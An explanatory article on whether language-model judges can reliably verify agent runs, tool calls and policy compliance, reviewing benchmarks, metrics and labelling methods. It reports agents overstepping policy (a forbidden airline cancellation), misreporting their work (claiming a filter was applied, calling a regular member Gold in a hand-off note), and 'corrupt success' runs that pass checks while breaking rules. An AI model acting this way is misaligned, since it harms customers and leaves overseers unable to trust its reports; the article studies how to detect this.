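# Whether language-model judges can reliably verify tool calls, policy compliance and agent runs

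## What a judge of agent runs must decide, and why agreement on chat answers is not enough

A language-model agent is a language model connected to software it can operate. A chatbot only writes replies, but an agent can also issue tool calls. These are structured requests to run a named function with stated argument values, such as `cancel_reservation` with a booking number. The software runs the function and returns a result. The agent reads the result and picks its next step, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. Operators usually give the agent a policy, a set of written rules on what it may, must and must not do.

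An agent run, or trajectory, is the full record of one task: the user's messages, the agent's reasoning and tool calls, the results of those calls, and the final reply. People are too slow and too expensive to evaluate every run, so operators and researchers often use a judge, a second language model prompted to read the run and return a verdict such as pass or fail.

Instead of a judge, a benchmark can use an end-state check, a program that compares the database after the run with the state it should be in. A live service can rarely do this, because nobody has written down the correct final state for a new customer request. Judges matter most in these cases, but their mistakes are also hardest to notice because there is no correct answer to compare against.

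### One cancelled booking, three questions

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran agents through 2,160 simulated conversations from tau2-bench, a public benchmark in which an agent serves airline or shop customers under a written policy. In one conversation, a customer asks the airline's agent to cancel a reservation. The policy does not allow this cancellation, so the agent should refuse. It calls `cancel_reservation` anyway, the database records the cancellation, and the conversation ends politely.

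Im scored this run in several ways, and the scores conflict. The end-state check fails it because a reservation that should still exist is gone. A GPT-4.1-mini judge, which read the messages and tool calls but not the policy, passes it. A simple rule that uses no model compares whether the task called for a data change with whether one happened. It marks the run as a forbidden write, meaning a change to stored data that the policy did not allow in that case.

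*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. An agent may write that a flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The airline run is harder to judge because the agent's words and the database agree, so comparing them reveals no mismatch.

There are three separate things one could ask about this run:

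- Was the call correct? The agent chose the function that fits the customer's request, and the database carried it out without an error. The call was still wrong, because no cancellation was due.
- Was the policy followed? No, but to see this a judge needs the text of the rule and the facts about the booking that the rule depends on.
- Was the case handled correctly? The customer got exactly what they asked for. Correct handling was a refusal, so the answer is again no.

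All three answers are "no" here, but they can easily differ in other runs. If the agent cancels an eligible booking but skips an identity check that the policy requires, the database ends up right even though the agent broke the policy. If the agent refuses a customer who was entitled to cancel, it mishandles the case without making a bad tool call.

Two people labelled 120 of Im's conversations on three axes close to these questions. After settling their disagreements, they counted 83 runs as compliant with the policy but only 68 as correctly handled, so at least 15 runs followed the policy and were still handled incorrectly. The sample deliberately over-represents runs on which the automatic scores disagreed, so these counts can't be used to estimate how common such runs are. Anthropic describes a tau2-bench flight task in which its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy and reached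 a better solution for the user than the one in the answer key, but the benchmark scored the run as a failure.

A verdict of "pass" means little, then, until one knows which question it answers.

### How researchers validated judges of chat answers

Much of the confidence in language-model judges comes from work on chatbots. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including writing, mathematics and coding, and collected answers from six models. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes for the better answer or a tie. GPT-4 then judged the same pairs.

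When both sides picked a winner, GPT-4 agreed with the human voter 85% of the time on the first turn, while two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. In a second test, which used votes by visitors to a public website, GPT-4 agreed with the voters 87% of the time. The common claim that judges agree with people over 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other, is based on these figures.

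This is good evidence about preferences. On a random question, GPT-4 predicts a random voter's choice roughly as well as another voter would, at a small fraction of the cost. But the 85% excludes ties. With ties included, GPT-4 agrees with humans 66% of the time and humans agree with each other 63% of the time, while random verdicts would give 33%. Agreement also depends on which models wrote the answers. It was about 70% for pairs of models of similar quality and rose to nearly 100% as the gap between the models grew. Anyone can therefore raise the figure without improving the judge, by choosing easier pairs.

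In a small experiment in the same paper, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair in both orders. GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. In one example, it could solve the problem when asked separately, but the answers it was grading misled it. When the researchers had GPT-4 solve each problem first and included its solution in the grading prompt as a reference, the failures dropped to 3 of 20.

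The gap between predicting votes and recognising correct answers persists in models newer than GPT-4, even though one would not expect a current model to fail on school mathematics. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including models released as late as March 2026, on the MT-Bench votes and on JudgeBench, a set of 350 answer pairs labelled for objective correctness. All 21 judges scored between 79% and 85% on the votes, but their JudgeBench scores ranged from 64.5% to 96.4%. Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Opus 4.6 were less than one point apart on the votes (84.1% and 84.8%) but 29 points apart on correctness (66.4% and 95.6%).

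The best judges can clearly tell correct answers from incorrect ones, but agreement with the MT-Bench votes is a poor test of that ability. A team that chose its judge by that agreement could have ended up with either model.

### What a predictor can score without reading for meaning

The labels themselves may explain why human votes separate judges so poorly. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested them in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* by training three deliberately crude predictors on the text of the answers, without the questions. The first predictor received only the length. The second received ten simple statistics, such as counts of punctuation marks, digits, capital letters and hedging words, and the third received short sequences of characters.

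Such a predictor picked the answer that human voters preferred in 67.4% of 2,575 MT-Bench pairs. Guessing gives 50%. On three other public sets of paired answers, it was right on between 54.7% and 62.4% of pairs. The lowest figure was for RM-Bench, whose designers deliberately varied the style of its answers, so the problem seems at least partly avoidable. On a set whose labels followed directly from how the texts were generated, the predictor was right on 99.6% of pairs.

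The label "surface form" is slightly inaccurate, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because character sequences carry some content, and a run of five letters can be most of a word. They also cannot explain why the MT-Bench votes are so predictable. Based on their theory, they expected labels from human readers to be harder to recover than labels fixed by how a text was produced, but they found the reverse. Either the theory is incomplete, or people's preferences between open-ended answers are largely preferences about length.

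If the second explanation is right, MT-Bench is still a valid measure of preference, since people may in fact like longer answers. But an agreement score then tells us less about how a judge reaches its verdicts. Going from 50% to 85% is a gain of 35 points, and a predictor that could not follow an argument could achieve about 17 of them. (The comparison is rough, because the two figures come from different selections of votes.) This does not show that GPT-4 or any other judge relies on surface form, but the score gives limited grounds for ruling that out. The airline needs to rule it out, because a polite, well-formed conversation that ends in a forbidden cancellation looks much like one that ends in a permitted cancellation.

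### How judging a run differs from choosing between answers

The goal of a preference test is to predict human votes, so the votes are correct more or less by definition. Judging the airline run means getting a fact right. The reservation would still be gone even if all 58 MT-Bench voters had found the conversation pleasant and helpful. People can help establish such facts, but only if they can see the policy and the data and answer a question about them.

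A chat judge also usually has a second answer to compare with, so it can miss a flaw that both answers share and still pick the better one. The airline's judge sees only one run and has to decide whether it is acceptable. Zheng and colleagues did have GPT-4 score each chat answer alone. With ties included, its agreement with people on the first turn was 60%, against 66% for direct comparison (without ties, the two methods were level). They warned that such absolute scores would probably fluctuate more than comparisons if the judge model changed. They also converted the scores back into comparisons before checking them against the human votes, so the experiment did not test absolute verdicts.

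When people vote on chat answers, the question and the two replies contain most of the evidence they need. In an agent run, the decisive detail may be one field in a tool result many messages before the end, and it may matter only in combination with a clause of the policy. Some of the evidence may not be in the text at all. A judge that reads only the conversation cannot confirm the agent's claim that a refund went through, and even a very capable judge cannot know that a cancellation was forbidden if it doesn't have the policy.

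Faults are also rare, at least in some settings. In Im's runs without extra safeguards, agents made forbidden writes in 19.3% of airline conversations but only 0.8% of retail ones. When faults are rare, a judge can look accurate while finding none, and most of its alarms will be false unless it very rarely flags a sound run. For *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, an early test of judges on whole runs, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,302 runs by agents that operate websites. The experts marked, among other things, whether the agent had taken unnecessary actions that could have side effects, such as buying several irrelevant products along with the right one. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, only about 7% of side-effect flags were right, even in the version that found 76% of the real cases.

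Finally, the two mistakes a judge of agent runs can make have different consequences. When a chat judge prefers the worse of two answers, the mistake is about equally serious whichever order they appeared in. If the airline's judge passes the forbidden cancellation (a false pass), the error stays in the database and nobody looks at it again. If it flags a correct run, a person spends a few minutes on a needless review. The false pass is probably much worse for an airline, but false alarms could also do real harm if the judge blocks actions as they happen.

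False passes are again the main worry in training. Developers sometimes let a judge select successful runs and then train a model on them, so every false pass puts a failed run into the training data. In tests by Lù and colleagues, 69.8% of the runs that the best judge passed had succeeded, and about three in ten were failures. Judges have improved since 2025, and this figure is not current. An agreement score counts false passes and false failures equally, so it can't show how many of the passed runs had failed.

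### The measures, on 100 runs

The standard measures are easiest to explain with a made-up example. Of 100 agent runs, 90 are correct and 10 are faulty according to the reference labels, which are the answers treated as right when scoring a judge. Three judges read all 100 runs. The first passes every run. The second, a lenient judge, flags 3 of the faulty runs and none of the correct ones. The third, a stricter judge, flags 8 of the faulty runs but also 9 of the correct ones.

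| Judge | Agreement with labels | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Cohen's kappa | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Lenient | 93% | 30% | 0% | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Strict | 89% | 80% | 10% | 0.53 | 0.85 |

Agreement is the share of runs on which the judge and the label match. The judge that never reads anything scores 90%, which is higher than the strict judge, even though the strict judge catches eight of the ten faults. The lenient judge scores highest, although it misses seven of them.

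The detection rate is the share of faulty runs that the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct runs that it flags. A judge that flags every run has a perfect detection rate, so both rates are needed. Both treat a faulty run as the positive case. Papers differ on this. Lù and colleagues count a successful run as positive, so a "false positive" in their results is a faulty run that the judge passed.

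Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that one would expect by chance. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected from how often each side gives each answer, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The strict judge flags 17 runs and passes 83. If it had assigned those verdicts at random, it would have matched the labels on 0.17 × 0.10 + 0.83 × 0.90 = 76.4% of runs. It matched on 89%, so kappa is (0.89 − 0.764) / (1 − 0.764), or about 0.53. For the judge that passes everything, expected and observed agreement are both 90%, so kappa is zero.

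AUROC applies to judges that give a graded score, such as a suspicion level from 0 to 100. It is the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen faulty run as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC does not depend on the alarm threshold. The judges in the table output only pass or fail, so many pairs tie and AUROC reduces to the average of the detection rate and the share of correct runs passed, which for the strict judge is (0.80 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.85.

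Im estimated that a judge that answered "compliant" every time would match the human labels for whether an agent had followed the policy on 68.8% of runs. The four automatic methods in the main comparison, two of them language-model judges, all scored lower, between 59.5% and 67.2%.

Kappa also has a weakness, since it can be low even when the raters perform well. Chen and colleagues had three people check edits that changed only the tone of a sentence. The raters agreed 97.6% of the time, but the corresponding statistic for three raters was 0.324 because almost every answer was "same".

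Kappa and agreement should also be checked to make sure they cover the same items. Norman and colleagues report 85% agreement on MT-Bench but a kappa of about 0.48, and attribute the drop to chance agreement. But their agreement figure excludes pairs that people called ties, while their kappa counts a tie as a third possible answer. If the three answers were equally common, correcting 85% for chance would only lower it to about 0.78, so most of the drop presumably comes from the ties.

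### Giving the same verdict twice

All the measures in the table compare a judge with reference labels. Labels are expensive, and it is much cheaper to run the judge again and check whether it gives the same verdict. This tests reliability, but it cannot test validity, which is whether the judge measures the property it was meant to measure. A judge that passes everything is perfectly reliable. Chen and colleagues prove this formally, then measure how judges respond to edits that should change a verdict and edits that should not.

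Real judges can come close to this. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, scored 0.992 out of 1 for self-consistency across repeated runs. It also had the strongest position bias of the 21 judges, with its choices 19 points away from an even split between positions. Its consistency came partly from repeating the same mistake. Im's main judge, the one that passed the airline run, gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of conversations but agreed with the end-state check on only 56.2%. The end-state check can also be wrong, so judge errors don't account for all of that gap, but the judge's consistency is not evidence that its verdicts were correct.

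Papers use "reliability" and "validity" inconsistently. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) counts "judgment validity", measured by accuracy and kappa against labels, as one of four components of reliability. Depending on the paper, a judge called "reliable" may have matched expert labels or only given the same answers when run again.

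## Fixing the question and the correct answers

To test whether a judge's verdicts are valid, you need a written statement of the property it should detect and a set of runs with known answers. The statement has to come first because, without it, two people labeling the same run may answer slightly different questions, and the judge may answer a third. This can spoil a study even when every judge reads the runs carefully.

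### Capable judges, wrong question

A June 2026 preprint reported that errors spread through a team of agents when the agents could read each other's messages. Sharing all messages raised the team's "hallucination rate" from 0.492 to 0.658, which the preprint called contamination. Rodrigues withdraws the claim in a new version of the study, *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026).

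The preprint's runs had saved only the judge's summaries, so Rodrigues re-scored a later version of the experiment. In it, a planner agent, a booking agent and an advisor agent plan a trip together. The booking agent's instructions contain a wrong destination, for example Lisbon when the trip is to Barcelona. In one condition the agents exchange no messages, and in the other each agent receives everything its teammates write. A judge compares each output with six true facts about the trip and flags every fact the output contradicts. In this version, sharing messages raised the flagged rate from 0.289 to 0.554.

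The judge was instructed to flag any incompatible statement, so it flags even messages that correctly point out an error. For example, if the planner notes that the booking record names Lisbon while the task names Barcelona, the judge flags the message because it contains a wrong destination.

Three new judges from three vendors labelled each fact in 1,832 outputs as asserted wrongly, attributed to another source, asserted correctly, or absent. A judge that flags every mention of a wrong value counts both of the first two labels, so the change it measures has two parts:

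$$\Delta H_{\text{mentioned}} = \Delta H_{\text{asserted}} + \Delta H_{\text{attributed}}$$

Under the new judges' labels, sharing messages raised mentions by 0.200 and changed assertions by −0.021 (95% interval −0.046 to 0.004). The planner and the advisor wrote 50 of the re-scored outputs in the message-sharing condition. By majority label, 49 of these attributed the wrong destination to someone else and one gave the correct destination.

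So the increase came from agents reporting the error, as they should. A team that chose its design by the original score would favour agents that hide disagreements. A more capable judge would not have fixed this, because the new judges largely agreed with the old one (kappa 0.71) on the question it had been asked.

No person has labelled these outputs yet, and agreement between the new judges shows only that their labels are consistent, not that they are correct. Later trials with Claude models as judges gave mixed results. Assertions fell by 0.051 when two judges had to agree on a label, but rose by 0.016 when either judge's label was enough. Mentions rose under both rules. There is therefore fairly strong evidence, at least in this experiment, that the original score mixed up assertions and mentions, but there may still be a small amount of real contamination.

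The airline judge from the previous section also needs a precisely defined question. If the question is "Did the agent violate the cancellation policy?", it should be clear in advance whether misquoting a rule counts as a violation, and whether offering a forbidden cancellation counts if the agent never carries it out. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) describes what can happen otherwise. On tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, one judge reversed a nine-point gap between two customer-service agents because it penalised a procedural habit that the benchmark's reward ignores. The judge may well have been right about the habit, but nobody could confirm that from the reference labels.

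### Where reference labels come from

Expert annotators can answer almost any question, including whether a refusal was justified, but they are slow. In *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing judges of agent runs, annotators needed about 20 minutes to label a tau-bench run and 30 to label a run that involved data-analysis code. At 20 minutes per label, labeling 300 runs twice takes 200 hours.

The typical weakness of expert labels is that experts disagree, and how much they disagree depends heavily on the question. When annotators for *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) judged whether a desktop agent had completed its whole task, two of them agreed on 89% to 99% of runs, depending on the agent. Annotators for *LongRCA Bench* (2026) had to find the step that caused a failure. They chose the same step in only 40.3% of pairs, and in 38.1% their choices were more than 20 steps apart.

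End-state checks require almost no resources per run once somebody has written down the expected state for each task. An agent's confident closing message cannot change the result. But the checks miss any error that leaves no trace in the data, such as a misquoted fee, and they reject good outcomes that the task's author did not foresee.

A program can also compare the agent's tool calls with a known correct sequence. This takes equally little compute and can identify the faulty call. However, it typically errs by marking harmless differences as wrong, such as when an agent looks up the booking before the customer or reaches the same result through a different function. Ignoring the order of read-only calls removes some of these errors, but the test writer still has to list every acceptable way of changing the data.

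The easiest way to get labels is to take a run that is supposedly correct and damage it, for instance by changing an argument value, so that the position of the fault is known exactly. *BabelJudge* (2026) defines nine kinds of damage for agent runs and always treats the original as the correct one. These labels are wrong if the original already contained a mistake or if the edit is harmless. Artificial faults may also be easier or harder to spot than the mistakes agents actually make.

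### How to label runs by hand

Studies from 2026 use fairly similar procedures for expert labels. Applied to the airline, a good one would go roughly like this:

1. Write the definitions and freeze them before choosing any runs, as the protocol in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) requires. Ideally the labellers are not the people who built the tasks. *ParanoiaEval* (2026) uses two separate pairs of experts for this reason or a similar one.
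2. Choose runs so that rare outcomes appear often enough. A random sample of 100 of Im's retail conversations, for instance, would contain about one forbidden write. An enriched sample needs reweighting before it can show how common the fault is.
3. Give the labellers the same policy, messages, calls and results that the judge receives. If they see more, some of the judge's apparent misreadings may only be missing evidence. To learn whether the verdicts are true, one also wants labels from people with full access to the data.
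4. Hide the judge's verdicts. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) does this to prevent anchoring, the tendency to drift towards an answer one has already seen.
5. Have two people label each run independently. They should cite the message or tool result behind each label, and they need an "unclear" option for runs that the evidence does not settle.
6. Calculate their agreement before they discuss anything. Then let them, or a third expert, settle the differences, and keep the original labels alongside the final ones.

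*Counsel* departs from step 4 by showing annotators the judge's output next to the run, because their task is to grade the errors that the judge marked. This is an efficient way to check how many flags are right, but it works poorly for finding faults that the judge missed, since nothing draws the annotators' attention to them.

Reporting reviewers' agreement only after they have discussed their labels would hide badly defined questions. Two reviewers for *CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of agents that fix visual software, labelled the same 32 runs. They agreed on all 32 about whether the agent had obtained the relevant information from the running program, but on only 2 about whether it had made a mistaken diagnosis. Many of the disagreements on questions like the second were about whether to write "not observed" or "unknown". *CUA-SWE* therefore treats these labels as exploratory.

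Apple researchers followed much of this procedure to validate a judge of agents that work with images and tools. For *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), Ma, Feng and colleagues had three experts independently label the same 100 runs, and the average kappa between pairs of experts was 0.78. The judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, matched the majority label on 86 runs. It caught 54 of the 56 faulty runs (a detection rate of 96%) but also failed 12 of the 44 correct ones (a false-alarm rate of 27%), so the success rates it produces are probably too low.

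### AgentRewardBench

AgentRewardBench, the benchmark by Lù and colleagues, remains a standard source of expert labels for whole runs. Its 1,302 runs cover 351 web tasks, which range from online shopping to updating records in corporate IT software. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-VL. Six experts who do research on web agents answered three questions about the runs:

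- Did the agent achieve the goal?
- Did it take unnecessary actions that could have side effects?
- Did it loop through actions without making progress?

The annotation produced 3,906 yes-or-no labels. To measure agreement, a second annotator labelled the GPT-4o agent's runs on WebArena, one of the five source benchmarks, and the two annotators agreed on whether the run succeeded in 89.3% of them. This check covered at most 100 runs and only the first question. It is decent evidence that experts can recognise success on WebArena, but it doesn't show how consistent the side-effect labels are.

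The experts also saw more than the judges did. They had a screenshot of every step and could open the website when that was not enough. The simplest judges received the agent's actions and reasoning, but only the final page. This probably caused some of the judges' errors. In one run, the agent wrote that it had applied a search filter when it had not, and the judge repeated the claim.

Lù and colleagues scored 12 language-model judges and the benchmarks' official rule-based checkers against the labels. Precision is the share of passed runs that had really succeeded, and recall is the share of successful runs that passed. The rule-based checkers had 83.8% precision but only 55.9% recall. No language-model judge reached 70% precision, and GPT-4o, which came closest, had 83.1% recall.

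These figures can be converted to the measures used for the 100 example runs. The published success rates imply that about 295 of the 1,106 test runs succeeded and 811 failed, which gives approximately:

| Scorer | Detection rate (failures caught) | False-alarm rate (successes rejected) | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official rules | 96% | 44% | 85% |
| GPT-4o judge | 87% | 17% | 86% |

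The official rules and the GPT-4o judge agree with the experts almost equally often, but they make very different mistakes. The rules would be the better filter for training data because they let fewer failures through. Neither measures an agent's success rate well. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent succeeded on 55.1% of WebArena runs according to the experts, 30.8% according to the rules and 64.1% according to the GPT-4o judge. The rules also rank the Qwen agent above the GPT-4o agent on WebArena (29.5% against 25.6%), although the experts found the GPT-4o agent clearly better (42.3% against 33.3%).

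However, "rule-based" covers very different programs. On WorkArena, where the rules check records in business software, they had 100% precision and 91.9% recall. On AssistantBench, where they compare a free-form answer with a reference, they had 25% precision and 12.5% recall, though the experts found only about eight successes there. One WebArena task asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine, and the rules reject a full sentence that correctly names the park because they accept only the exact text "Acadia National Park". These results are mostly evidence against exact text matching rather than against checking a database.

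The earlier judge scores are out of date. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested newer language-model judges on 292 of the runs and found precision between 77% and 89%, but recall between 35% and 65%. The newer judges have passed 70% precision, partly by being stricter, and they reject at least a third of the successful runs. They had no screenshots and only a shortened text version of the final page, so it is unclear how many of these rejections are due to poor judgement.

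### Errors in tasks and scorers

When a judge disagrees with a benchmark's answer key, the key is sometimes wrong. Dong, Ma and colleagues examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures (*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, 2026). Two language models labelled every run. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs, including all those on which the models disagreed, without seeing the models' labels or each other's.

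They found that 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong, with a 95% interval from 10.4% to 22.0%. In 10.7% of cases the scorer had rejected a successful run, and in 4.7% the task was broken. One task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. In another, the agent met a search-engine error and then a test to keep bots out. None of the 24 WorkArena failure verdicts were wrong, which fits the high recall of WorkArena's rules in AgentRewardBench.

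At first sight, 10.7% is hard to reconcile with the 44% of successes that the official rules rejected in AgentRewardBench. Most of the gap comes from the denominator. The rules failed about 909 of the test runs there, and about 130 of those had succeeded. That is 44% of the successes but only 14% of the failures, because failures were so much more common. (The two results are not independent, since 93 of the 150 audited runs come from AgentRewardBench.)

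Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, so their audit could not find false passes, and corrections based on it can only raise scores. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) also corrects outcomes in only one direction, changing wrongly failed runs to successes. Its reviewers do follow a strict rule for making changes, however. They accept evidence from the website's state first, then screenshots and the results of actions, and never a claim that rests on the agent's memory alone. They also publish the scores before and after correction.

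Task errors are common enough to expect in any new benchmark. *Surfer 2* (2025), a paper on a web agent, reports correcting 71 WebArena tasks that had wrong labels. Ma and colleagues had people review 300 generated tasks that had passed automatic quality filters, and the reviewers corrected about 50 and removed 42. Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen note in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) that Tau-bench also had flawed and ambiguous tasks. The third version of Tau-bench fixes a number of them.

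*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) traces errors that automatic checks miss because the process that generates a reference answer and the process that replays it contain the same mistake. If people read only the runs on which the judge and the reference answer disagree, they would miss errors that the two have in common, so it is worth having them also read a sample of the runs on which the two agree.

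### Runs that pass but break the rules

AgentRewardBench mostly exposes good runs that the official scorer rejects. The opposite error is accepting a run that reaches the right end state by breaking the rules, which Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call "corrupt success" in *Beyond Task Completion*. They ran three agents on tau-bench's airline and retail tasks, four times per task, then gave GPT-5 the policy, the task's answer key and the full transcript to judge each run.

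It checked whether the agent followed the policy, described the policy accurately, did what it claimed to have done, reported data correctly, respected the user's wishes, and answered the user's questions. A passing run counted as corrupt if it failed any of these six checks. Between 27% and 78% of passing runs were corrupt, depending on the agent and domain.

| Agent | Corrupt share of retail passes | Corrupt share of airline passes | Airline passes with a policy-compliance violation |
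|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27% | 27% | 11% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 56% | 38% | 15% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 76% | 78% | 28% |

(The last column is a rough estimate from the published case counts.)

Some of these violations would matter a lot to a customer. One agent changed a booking correctly but gave the departure time as 5 p.m. when the flight left at 11 p.m. Another looked up a customer who claimed to be a Gold member and saw that her membership was regular. It still described her as a Gold member in its note to a human colleague, who might have given her compensation she was not entitled to. Both runs passed the end-state check because the database was as expected.

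The headline numbers come from a language-model judge, but false flags are probably a minor problem. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs that the judge had called corrupt and confirmed between 93.8% and 95.2%, depending on the agent. Removing the rest would lower the headline numbers from 78% to about 74% and from 27% to about 25%. The reviewers knew that the judge had flagged every run they read, so anchoring may have raised the confirmation rates, but it would have to be severe to make the effect disappear.

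An automatic check of the flags for unnecessary or forbidden actions found that in 215 of 238 cases the agent had made a call that was not on the task's list of expected calls. This is weaker support for the flags than it looks, because the judge had seen the answer key.

The reviewers read only the runs the judge flagged, so nobody measured how many violations it missed, and the true rates could be higher. This matters most for comparing the agents, because GPT-5 was the judge and also had the lowest or joint-lowest share of corrupt successes in both domains. If it missed faults in its own runs, those faults would be in the unflagged runs, which nobody read. A blind review of a random sample of those runs would help show whether it did.

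The broad definition of "corrupt" probably affects the headline figure more than the judge's errors do. It covers forbidden actions and misstatements, but also some fairly mild faults, such as explaining a rule without mentioning an exception. Counting only violations of policy compliance lowers the airline figures to between 11% and 28%, and even that category includes unnecessary transfers to a human. "78% corrupt" therefore does not mean that 78% of passing runs contained a serious violation such as a forbidden cancellation.

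The answer key is a problem here too. In one run, a simulated customer with a family emergency asks for a cancellation that the policy does not allow. The agent refuses and offers her a new booking, which the policy permits. She accepts but ends the conversation in the same message, so the agent never makes the booking. The benchmark passes the run because the database has not changed. If the agent had made the booking, the benchmark would have failed the run.

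## Checking individual tool calls and their arguments

The forbidden cancellation in Im's airline run happened in a single tool call. A judge that checks calls one at a time could in principle catch such a call before the software runs it. There are several ways for a call, or a short sequence of calls, to be wrong:

- The agent picks the wrong function, such as changing a booking that the customer wanted to cancel.
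- It leaves out a required argument, or adds one that the function doesn't accept.
- It fills in the wrong value, such as another customer's booking number.
- It makes the calls in the wrong order.
- It covers only part of the request, such as cancelling one of two bookings.

Every function comes with a schema, a machine-readable list of its arguments, their types and sometimes their permitted values. From the schema alone, ordinary code can check that a call can be parsed, the function exists, the required arguments are present and their types are right. It can't check whether a value is the one the customer meant. A call to `cancel_reservation` with a well-formed booking number passes all of these checks even if the booking belongs to another customer.

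A program can check more if it has the correct call for comparison. In *One Model to Critique Them All*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2025) score a call by the share of arguments whose name and value both match the correct call, so an agent that gets one of three values wrong scores 2/3. They give zero if the agent makes the wrong number of calls. A live service rarely has the correct call. Without it, checking whether the agent chose the right function, filled in the right values and covered the whole request requires judgment, as do most checks on the order of the calls.

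### FC-RewardBench

Schema checks leave most of the work undone, at least on the errors that Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025) collected for *ToolRM*. Their benchmark, FC-RewardBench, has 1,500 single-turn requests from a public test of tool use. Each comes with the correct call and a wrong call that a real model made. In 650 of the wrong calls the fault is an argument value, for instance a `player_count` of 5 where the request implies 6. Another 403 name the wrong function and 245 contain the wrong number of calls. Only 124, about 8%, have a fault that the schema is certain to reveal, such as a missing required argument or a wrong type. (Some of the 403 wrong function names may not exist at all, and a program would catch those too.)

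A judge taking this test sees both calls in random order and picks the better one. Agarwal and colleagues tried six open-weight models with 70 to 685 billion parameters, and all of them chose correctly more than 80% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. This is weaker evidence than it seems because, as with chat answers, choosing between two calls is easier than judging one on its own. Many of the wrong calls are also probably crude, since 687 of them come from a model with half a billion parameters. Li and colleagues considered the wrong calls too easy for strong judges and adapted the benchmark into a harder one that includes multi-turn tasks. On the harder benchmark, small models that they had trained to compare tool calls beat Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3. Training raised the small models' accuracy by up to 14%, or up to 18% in the version published as *ToolRM* (2026), which shares its title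 with the FC-RewardBench paper.

Every item in FC-RewardBench has a correct call, so the benchmark can't test whether a judge recognises when no call should be made. This gap may matter. Agarwal and colleagues trained a reward model, which scores each candidate call, and used it to pick the best of 32 attempts by a small agent. Total errors fell from 742 to 573, but cases where the agent made a call when no function fitted the request rose from 185 to 210. In the airline case, too, the right action was not to call `cancel_reservation`.

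### AgentJudgeBench

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of judges on tool calls so far. The researchers generated 3,808 business workflows, each with a request, 8 to 19 available functions and a correct sequence of two to five calls. They then rewrote each request at three levels of difficulty by making it vaguer, without changing the correct sequence. Five models, from SmolLM3 3B to GPT-5.4, wrote calls for these requests, and six judges scored the calls, once with the correct sequence in the prompt and once without. The judges were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, QwQ-32B and two sizes of GPT-OSS.

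A program also scored each set of calls from 0 to 1 in four ways:

- Tool selection starts at 1 and falls with every missing or extra function.
- Parameter structure is 1 for a call whose argument names match the correct ones exactly, 0.5 if there are extra names and 0 if any are missing.
- Sequence accuracy is the share of positions at which the agent called the expected function.
- Query coverage is the share of expected functions that the agent called at all.

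The judge gives 0, 0.5 or 1 for each. If $p_r^m$ is the program's score for workflow $r$ on measure $m$, and $\ell_r^m$ is the judge's, then

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{r=1}^{N}\frac{1}{4}\sum_{m=1}^{4}\left(1-\left|p_r^m-\ell_r^m\right|\right)$$

In one workflow, a user asks whether a purchase of $184.73 is unusual for them. The correct sequence measures how unusual the time was, then the amount, and then combines the two results. The agent calls the same three functions but measures the amount before the time. The program gives 0.33 for sequence accuracy, because only the third call is in its expected place, and 1 for the other three measures. The judge, QwQ-32B, gives 1 for all four, so its alignment is (1 + 1 + 0.33 + 1) / 4, or 83.3%. The first two calls don't depend on each other, so the judge's score for sequence accuracy is arguably right, even though it lowers the alignment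 by 17 points.

The same example shows a more serious limitation, which is that AgentJudgeBench doesn't test argument values. The agent's third call contained placeholders where the two results should have been, but it still received full marks for its arguments because the program checks only their names. The prompt also forbids the judges to evaluate values. The benchmark therefore leaves out the most common error in FC-RewardBench. Alignment on it is evidence about whether a judge can check the outline of a plan, but very little evidence about whether the judge would notice a wrong booking number.

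Verma and colleagues also had people check the program's scores on 120 hard workflows, one person per workflow. The checkers agreed with 92.7% of the scores overall but only 82.5% for parameter structure, mostly because the program penalised extra arguments that the schema allows. They could see each score before judging it, so anchoring may have raised these figures. When the human corrections replaced the program's scores, QwQ-32B fell from first to third of the six judges and GPT-OSS-120B came first.

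### What a judge that always answers 1 would score

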